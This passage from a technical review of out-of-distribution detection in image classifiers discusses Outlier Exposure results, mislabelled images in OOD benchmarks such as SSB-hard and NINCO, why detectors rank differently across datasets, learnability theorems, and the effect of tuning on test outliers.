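| OE, YFCC-15M | 97.5% | 90.2% | 88.2% | 80.5% |

With the tiny images, OE scored close to perfect on the six other datasets and improved results on held-out CIFAR classes. With YFCC-15M, a collection 50 times as large, it did almost as well on the six datasets but slightly worsened results on the held-out classes. Only the tiny images come from the same source as CIFAR's pictures, so they match them in everything but the object. This difference barely affects scores on the six other datasets, two of which, the resized LSUN scenes and the similar iSUN scenes, may be easy to detect for reasons unrelated to what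 they show.

The near-perfect scores also depend on using CIFAR-10 as the ID data. With CIFAR-100 instead, in the supplement to *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, OE with the tiny images raised the average AUROC on the same six datasets only from 78.7% to 79.6%. AUROC rose about ten points on house numbers and nine on textures but fell four to seven points on each of the LSUN and iSUN sets. The paper describes its CIFAR-100 results as consistent with the main findings, which is hard to accept for OE.

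On larger images, OE did worse than ordinary training. The paper trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, birds, cars and aircraft, each with an easy and a hard set of unknown classes. Over these eight tests, AUROC averages 84.1% for ordinary training, 81.0% for OE with Places and 74.2% for OE with YFCC-15M. (The paper prints 71.1% for the last of these, which does not match its own figures.)

OE with Places did worse than ordinary training on birds, cars and aircraft, where the classes differ in fine details. On the easy set of unknown birds, for example, AUROC fell from 88.3% to 79.2%. On ImageNet, the largest of the four tasks, OE with Places was slightly ahead, with 82.4% against 80.3% on the easy classes. These figures fit a problem with fine-grained classes better than the failure to scale that the paper describes. The Places images show scenes such as streets and kitchens, which don't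 train a network to tell a new species from a known one.

The paper measured the average distance in feature space from each test image to its nearest outliers, to test whether this distance explains the results. Detection got worse as the distance grew, on both small and large datasets. The relationship disappeared in a further experiment with CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. The paper suggests this happened because CLIP had already learned from the YFCC-15M photographs, so treating them as outliers damaged its features.

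### Known objects in the OOD sets, unknown objects in ImageNet

All of these scores are accurate only if no known class appears in the OOD images. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet-1K. They found ImageNet objects in 41.6% of the SSB-hard images, 25.6% of Textures, 4.9% of OpenImage-O and 2.5% of the iNaturalist plants, all of which OpenOOD uses. The share was 59.5% for the Places subset used in older papers.

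Some of these errors come from the labels, such as an OOD set that includes "hayfield" although "hay" is an ImageNet class. Others come from incidental objects, such as a zebra in a picture from the "striped" texture class. Incidental objects put better networks at a disadvantage. In a photograph of an empty desert road, a vision transformer confidently recognised a roadside pole ("pole" is an ImageNet class), and the test counted this as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole, had low confidence and got credit for rejecting the image.

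When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, error rates fell, in some cases by more than half, and the gaps between detectors widened. On Species, a set of images of animals, plants and fungi, FPR95 (the share of out-of-distribution images accepted when 95% of in-distribution images are accepted) fell by 25.6 points for softmax confidence and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance.

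Their definition is strict, because one known object in the background makes an image ID. A detector that rejected every clean SSB-hard image and treated the contaminated 41.6% like any other ID image would have an AUROC of 58.4% × 1 + 41.6% × 0.5, or 79.2%. Yet Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) report 92.7% on SSB-hard in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, for a strong recent network with the best of 21 detectors. To score that high, the detector must have flagged many images that contain a known object as OOD. Under the strict definition those are errors that raise the score, though many may be correct if an image should be judged by its main object.

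In response, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a dataset that avoids the question by leaving out every doubtful image. They inspected each candidate themselves and kept 5,879 images in 64 classes. They also made a set of simple synthetic images like those a broken camera might produce. Many detectors failed on these, including some that did well on photographs.

The opposite error occurs inside ImageNet, where some images show none of the 1,000 classes. A recent relabeling of the 50,000 validation images left 2,597 without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two annotators examine each of these, using reverse image search, a language model's description and pictures of similar classes. A third annotator joined them to settle disagreements. They found that 962 images did show an ImageNet class, 980 were too ambiguous to judge, and 655 clearly showed something else, such as a Denison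 barb, a small fish that ImageNet labels as an electric ray.

These 655 images are a very hard test. With the best detector for each dataset, the same network had an FPR95 of 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on the new set. A model that compares images with written class names did best when a language model supplied a list of lookalikes for every class. Its FPR95 was 51.3% with that list and 6.0% when the list contained the correct names. The model's features could evidently separate most of these objects from the known classes, but only when it was given the right alternatives. Rozumnyi and colleagues did not test any training method designed for OOD detection, so it is unknown whether one would help.

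The test consists of images that ImageNet's human labellers had mislabelled, so an FPR95 of 65% does not indicate how often a detector would fail in ordinary use. The mislabelled images also do not undermine older results, because they make up 1.3% of the validation set and leaving them on the ID side can change an AUROC by at most 1.3 points. The known objects in SSB-hard could have a much larger effect.

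## Why a design that works on one dataset fails on another

Designs rank differently from one dataset to another partly because some test images are mislabelled. Cleaning the benchmarks would leave at least five other causes, each with its own remedy.

### Different outliers call for different signals

*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) presents two small datasets of points in a plane on which two common scores give opposite results. One score is the confidence of a linear classifier, and the other is the distance to the nearest training point. Both models sort the known classes perfectly. Both scores are post-hoc detectors, which are applied to a trained model, so the results don't cover training methods.

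In the first dataset, the known classes are tight clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the outliers cluster around (6.5, 6.5). The boundary between the classes runs roughly halfway between them, so the outliers are about three times as far from it as the known points are. The linear classifier is therefore more confident about the outliers than about any known point, and its AUROC is 0%, while using distance instead gives 100%.

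In the second dataset, one class is a ring of nine points with a radius of 2.5, plus six stray points near (−0.8, −0.8). The other class is a distant ring of 15 points, and the outliers lie near (0, 0), between the two classes. The outliers are closer to the boundary than any known point, so confidence has an AUROC of 100%. But they are only about 1.1 from the stray points, whereas neighbours on the first ring are 1.7 apart. The distance score therefore ranks many known points as more unusual than the outliers, and its AUROC is 32.5%. Small changes to the distance score also have large effects. Using the average distance to the points of the closest class raises AUROC to 100%, and averaging over both classes lowers it to 0%.

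For real networks, the usual distance score is the *Mahalanobis distance*. It uses the mean $\mu_k$ of each class's features and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes:

$$d(x) = \min_k\; (h(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_k)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each difference relative to the usual spread. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a difference of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the score in the first feature and 25 in the second.

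Tajwar and colleagues compared this score with confidence, with a distance method of their own, and with ODIN. ODIN divides the logits by a large temperature and can also shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises confidence. They trained ResNet-34 networks on three datasets and paired these with seven OOD datasets, leaving out pairs with shared classes, for 16 pairs in all. No method beat any other on all 16. Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12 pairs when the networks trained on all the data, but on only 3 when they trained on a tenth of it. Among the six possible match-ups between the four methods, four changed winner. These are some of the AUROC figures:

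| ID data | OOD data | Share of training data | Confidence | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 100% | 86.7% | 85.6% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 10% | 77.8% | 79.0% | 72.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 100% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 10% | 60.5% | 55.5% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 100% | 80.7% | 81.2% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 10% | 55.8% | 52.8% | 82.3% |

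Tajwar and colleagues attribute Mahalanobis's decline to the covariance matrix, which takes many examples to estimate. With the 512 features of a standard ResNet-34, the matrix has about 131,000 distinct entries, and a tenth of CIFAR-10 is only 5,000 images. That can't be the whole explanation, because on house numbers Mahalanobis held up far better than the scores that need no such matrix. The networks' accuracy also fell, from 96% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 79% to 37% on CIFAR-100.

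Counting wins also makes the methods look further apart than they are. With all the training data, AUROC averages 88.4% for confidence, 88.5% for ODIN and 89.9% for Mahalanobis over the 16 pairs.

The toy figures do not carry over to trained designs, because training can change the features and the boundary. A network that also trained on outliers from all over the plane could probably solve both toy datasets. But a trained design still has to turn each input into a score, and its training usually strengthens one signal. Outlier Exposure (OE) works on confidence, LogitNorm on the length of the logit vector, and DUQ on the distance to a centroid. The choice of signal can matter a lot, since BootOOD's feature-length score was the best one on CIFAR-10 but worse than chance on CIFAR-100. The effect of dataset size probably carries over too, especially to DDU, which estimates a separate covariance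 matrix for every class.

Combining several signals helps on some datasets but not others. Li and colleagues added a network's normalised Mahalanobis score to its confidence. The sum helped some networks detect textures, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist plants or on ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21K images whose classes do not overlap with the standard 1,000. ViM, which combines features and logits, was no more consistent. Combining scores helps when they fail on different images, but it cannot remove feature overlap.

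### Features the classifier had no reason to learn

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and then tested it on images of dogs. The network was 95% accurate on its own classes. But it could classify those without learning features that distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two animals overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. The same network might detect a different kind of outlier well, so its score depends on which class the researchers hold out.

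To measure this problem in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" for each of several ImageNet networks. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns from examples of both ID and OOD features. Real detectors don't have examples of both. The oracle still could not fully separate ImageNet from the harder OOD sets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong because a detector with a curved boundary might separate features that a linear one cannot. But the oracle had a large advantage over any practical method.

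A second experiment showed that even when features carry the useful information, differences in irrelevant directions can obscure it. The researchers reduced the features to between 32 and 256 principal components, the directions in which the combined ID and OOD features vary most, and kept whichever number gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. For vision transformers, it closed almost the entire gap to the oracle.

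The directions useful for detection differ between OOD sets. For one transformer, using the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but made it much worse on textures and iNaturalist plants. Relative Mahalanobis, a variant meant to discount irrelevant directions using only ID data, gave the transformers little or no improvement.

These results bear differently on the various trained designs:

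- Regularizers such as LogitNorm add no examples of anything new, so the airplane, cat and truck network would still have little reason to learn what a dog looks like.
- OE and reject classes do supply a reason, but only for features that separate the known classes from the outliers in training. That is how a network trained with cups and skyscrapers came to miss hamsters.
- Spectral normalization tries to keep all differences between inputs. If it succeeds, it also keeps the irrelevant ones, which is exactly what hurt the Mahalanobis distance.

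There is good evidence that training on more kinds of images helps. A ResNet-50 accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD images when confidence was the score and the threshold was set to accept 95% of ImageNet images. A much larger transformer, pretrained with DINOv2 on images from the internet, accepted 56%. The oracle's error for that transformer was still above 5%, though DINOv2 dates from 2023 and newer models may do better.

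Some of the benefit of pretraining comes from having already seen the "unknown" classes. In a comparison of 54 networks, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, with hardly any difference in accuracy, but ImageNet-OOD is itself drawn from ImageNet-21K. The advantage is legitimate, since a network trained on more kinds of object is more useful in practice. However, the score doesn't show how the network would handle an object that was also missing from its pretraining data.

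### Doubt about the label is not unfamiliarity

As a signal of unfamiliarity, confidence in a label can fail in both directions.

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one of the 1,000 classes. A picture of a desk with a keyboard on it has two valid labels, and a softmax network that recognises both may give each 50%. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such images and confirmed that networks were much less sure about them than about other ImageNet images. With these images as the in-distribution data and ImageNet-OOD as the out-of-distribution data, AUROC was only about 60%. The same detector will therefore score lower on a dataset of crowded scenes than on one of single, centred objects, even if it is equally good at detecting new kinds of object.

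Networks can also be confident on kinds of input that were absent from their training data. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it classified real trucks. Networks trained on ImageNet were as confident on the "striped" class of the Textures dataset as on ordinary ImageNet images, and every logit-based score was close to chance at telling the two apart.

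The striped images are weaker evidence than they look, because Bitterwolf's team found a zebra among them, and a network that confidently answers "zebra" for that image is right. An experiment with text raises a similar doubt. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When BART accepted 95% of familiar pairs, it also accepted 96% of pairs from another dataset, SNLI, so it was no better than chance at telling the two apart. But SNLI has the same three labels and differs mainly in that its sentences come from image captions. This is a covariate shift, so confidence may be justified. A dataset with a different task, matching questions to sentences from Wikipedia, is a fairer test, and BART accepted 83% of its pairs.

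Doubt about the label is a good reason to abstain when the network may well be wrong, as with a blurred digit that could be a 1 or a 7. For the image of the desk and keyboard, either answer would be correct, so doubt about which to choose is not a good reason to abstain.

A better solution is to change the network's outputs. With a separate yes/no output for each class, a network can give both "desk" and "keyboard" 95% when an image shows both, and give every class a low value when the image shows none of them. Reject classes, discriminators, ensembles and Dirichlet outputs are also meant to report unfamiliarity separately from ambiguity. These changes handle the images that have several valid labels, but they help less with the dogs if their features overlap with those of trucks.

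### "Everything else" has no distribution

The arguments so far concern particular networks and scores. A more general argument is that no method could work for every kind of OOD input, however well it is trained.

Suppose a detector gives each input a single number, and many different inputs share each number. Anyone who knows the detector can construct an OOD source that produces exactly the same spread of numbers as the ID data, but uses only some of the inputs behind each one. The detector then does no better than chance. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved this even for a detector that knows the ID distribution perfectly. (This Zhang led neither OpenOOD v1.5 nor R-Tuning.)

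In one example, the ID data are points from a two-dimensional bell curve centred on zero, and the score is the probability density at each point. The OOD points come from the same curve, but whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs, the sign of the second is flipped. This leaves two of the four quadrants empty. Flipping a sign doesn't change a point's distance from the centre, so its density stays the same and the score can't separate OOD points from ID points. Scoring points by the product of their coordinates would do better. Every OOD point has a positive product, but only half of the ID points do, which gives an AUROC of 75%. No score can do better here, because the ID points with positive products have the same distribution as the OOD points. But the new score would miss other kinds of OOD data.

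A trained network also reduces its input to a score, so the result applies to trained designs too. The argument's weak point is its contrived OOD sources. In the example, every OOD point could have come from the ID data, and few people would want a detector to flag such points.

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), asked a question closer to practice. In ordinary supervised learning, enough training examples bring a model's error close to the best that its type of model can achieve, whatever the source of the data. Is there a similar guarantee for OOD detection? Let a *domain* D be an ID distribution paired with an OOD distribution, and let $R_D(h)$ be the expected loss of a rule h on a mix of the two. An algorithm A sees n labelled ID examples S and no OOD ones. Detection is *learnable* over a set of domains if some algorithm satisfies

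$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n)\to 0$$

for every domain in the set, where $\mathcal{H}$ contains the rules that the type of model can express.

If the set contains every possible domain, the answer is no for any useful type of model, because ID and OOD inputs can overlap. Suppose a certain kind of image makes up 20% of ID inputs and 60% of OOD inputs. If a tenth of all inputs are OOD, accepting these images causes errors on 6% of inputs and rejecting them causes errors on 18%, so the best rule accepts them. If half of all inputs are OOD, accepting them causes errors on 30% of inputs and rejecting them causes errors on 10%, so the best rule rejects them. The ID examples contain no information about which case applies.

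Fang and colleagues proved that detection is still not learnable over the set of all non-overlapping domains if the detection rules can accept infinitely many inputs and have limited flexibility, as those of a fixed-size neural network generally do. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that it remains unlearnable without either condition and under a weaker definition of success. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and without further assumptions an OOD source could lie in any of them. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved similar impossibility results for AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks inputs.

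Guarantees can be made again once the possible OOD sources are restricted. The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's main results. "Eventually" means that some algorithm always reaches the required accuracy, but nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need.

| Assumption | Eventually | With a number known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD inputs do not overlap | no | no |
| They are more than a fixed distance τ apart | yes | yes, if the ID region has a limited size |
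| No overlap, and either the ID or the OOD density changes smoothly | yes | yes, if the ID region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | no, in two or more dimensions | no |
| No overlap, convex ID region, and the ID data have a density | yes | no |

The algorithm for the second row accepts an input only if no OOD source allowed by the assumption could have produced it, which means accepting everything within τ of a training example. It never accepts an OOD input, and it accepts more of the ID data as the examples fill the region. But filling the region can take too many examples. If ID inputs are spread evenly over a region 10τ wide in every direction, about a hundred well-placed examples will cover it in two dimensions, but 20 dimensions require more than $10^{20}$.

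Fang and colleagues proved that fully connected networks can learn out-of-distribution detection over non-overlapping domains only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number is too large for that to be useful, with about $10^{7398}$ possible images of CIFAR's size.

Their condition for a fixed set of ID datasets is closer to the practical question. In that case, detection is learnable if and only if, for each ID dataset, a single rule comes close to the lowest possible error on every OOD source considered. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the useful components changed from one OOD set to the next, which suggests that simple distance rules on a fixed set of features do not meet this condition.

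Garov and Chaudhuri answer the pessimists best by arguing that real data may have the properties that make detection possible. Far-OOD images plausibly satisfy the distance condition, and Fang and colleagues agree that a suitable type of model can learn to detect them. They consider near-OOD detection an open question because near-OOD inputs may overlap with the training data. Zhang and colleagues doubt that common test sets overlap with the training data, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from the source of CIFAR-10 however long they sampled, but they admit that this is untestable.

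If that is right, most failures happen because the models are imperfect, not because detection is impossible. Even a tiny imperfection can be enough. For example, with a million equally likely ID images and 10,000 OOD images, a model that moves 1% of its total probability evenly onto the OOD images makes each of them more likely than any ID image. Its average loss on ID data rises only from 13.816 to 13.826, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the error.

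Even with a perfect model, someone has to decide which inputs should count as unlike the training data. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a detector based on probability might flag dogs. That is right for someone looking for rare breeds but wrong for someone who wants to exclude animals other than dogs and cats.

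### Settings chosen with the test outliers

A method can also appear to work on a dataset because its designers tuned it to that dataset. Tajwar and colleagues measured how much such tuning can improve results. They tested ODIN with its two settings, the temperature and the size of the pixel shift, fixed in advance, and again with the best of 44 combinations for each OOD dataset. They made the same comparison for the Mahalanobis method's optional pixel shift.

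With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and house numbers as the OOD data, tuning raised ODIN's AUROC from 81.2% to 96.2%. Mahalanobis rose from 88.1% to 94.3%, so ODIN overtook it. The largest gains came with a tenth of the training data. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, ODIN's AUROC rose from 55.5%, close to chance, to 93.5%.

Over all 16 pairs with full training data, tuning added an average of 2.2 points to each method. The best and worst untuned methods differed by only 1.5 points, so a researcher who tuned a new method this way but not the baselines could report an improvement even if the methods were equally good.

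The test sets contain thousands of images, so the gain is not due to chance. The settings suit those outliers but may not suit others. For a CIFAR-100 network, the best pixel shift was zero when the outliers were CIFAR-10 images and 0.01 when they were house numbers. The best shift for house numbers also changed with the amount of training data. The value that worked best with the full training set gave very poor results with a tenth of it.

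Trained designs have at least as many settings, including the weight of the auxiliary loss, the margins, the length of training and the outlier collection. Retraining a network 44 times takes a lot of compute, so researchers may try fewer combinations, but the same bias applies. That bias may partly explain why Lee's GAN-based method, tuned on images from each test set, did much worse when Hendrycks's team ran it with default settings.

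Developers who know which outliers to expect can legitimately tune on them. For example, a factory camera that must reject three known kinds of foreign object should be tuned on those three. Otherwise, developers usually tune on substitutes, such as the noise images used for LogitNorm or the separate tuning images in OpenOOD. This avoids tuning on the test outliers, but it can still favour methods whose best settings happen to be similar for the substitutes and the test outliers.

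The ranking of methods can also change with the amount of training data, even when every method has the same access to the test outliers. With both methods tuned separately for each pair, ODIN beat Mahalanobis on 5 of the 16 pairs when the networks were trained on all the training data, and on 10 when they were trained on a tenth of it.
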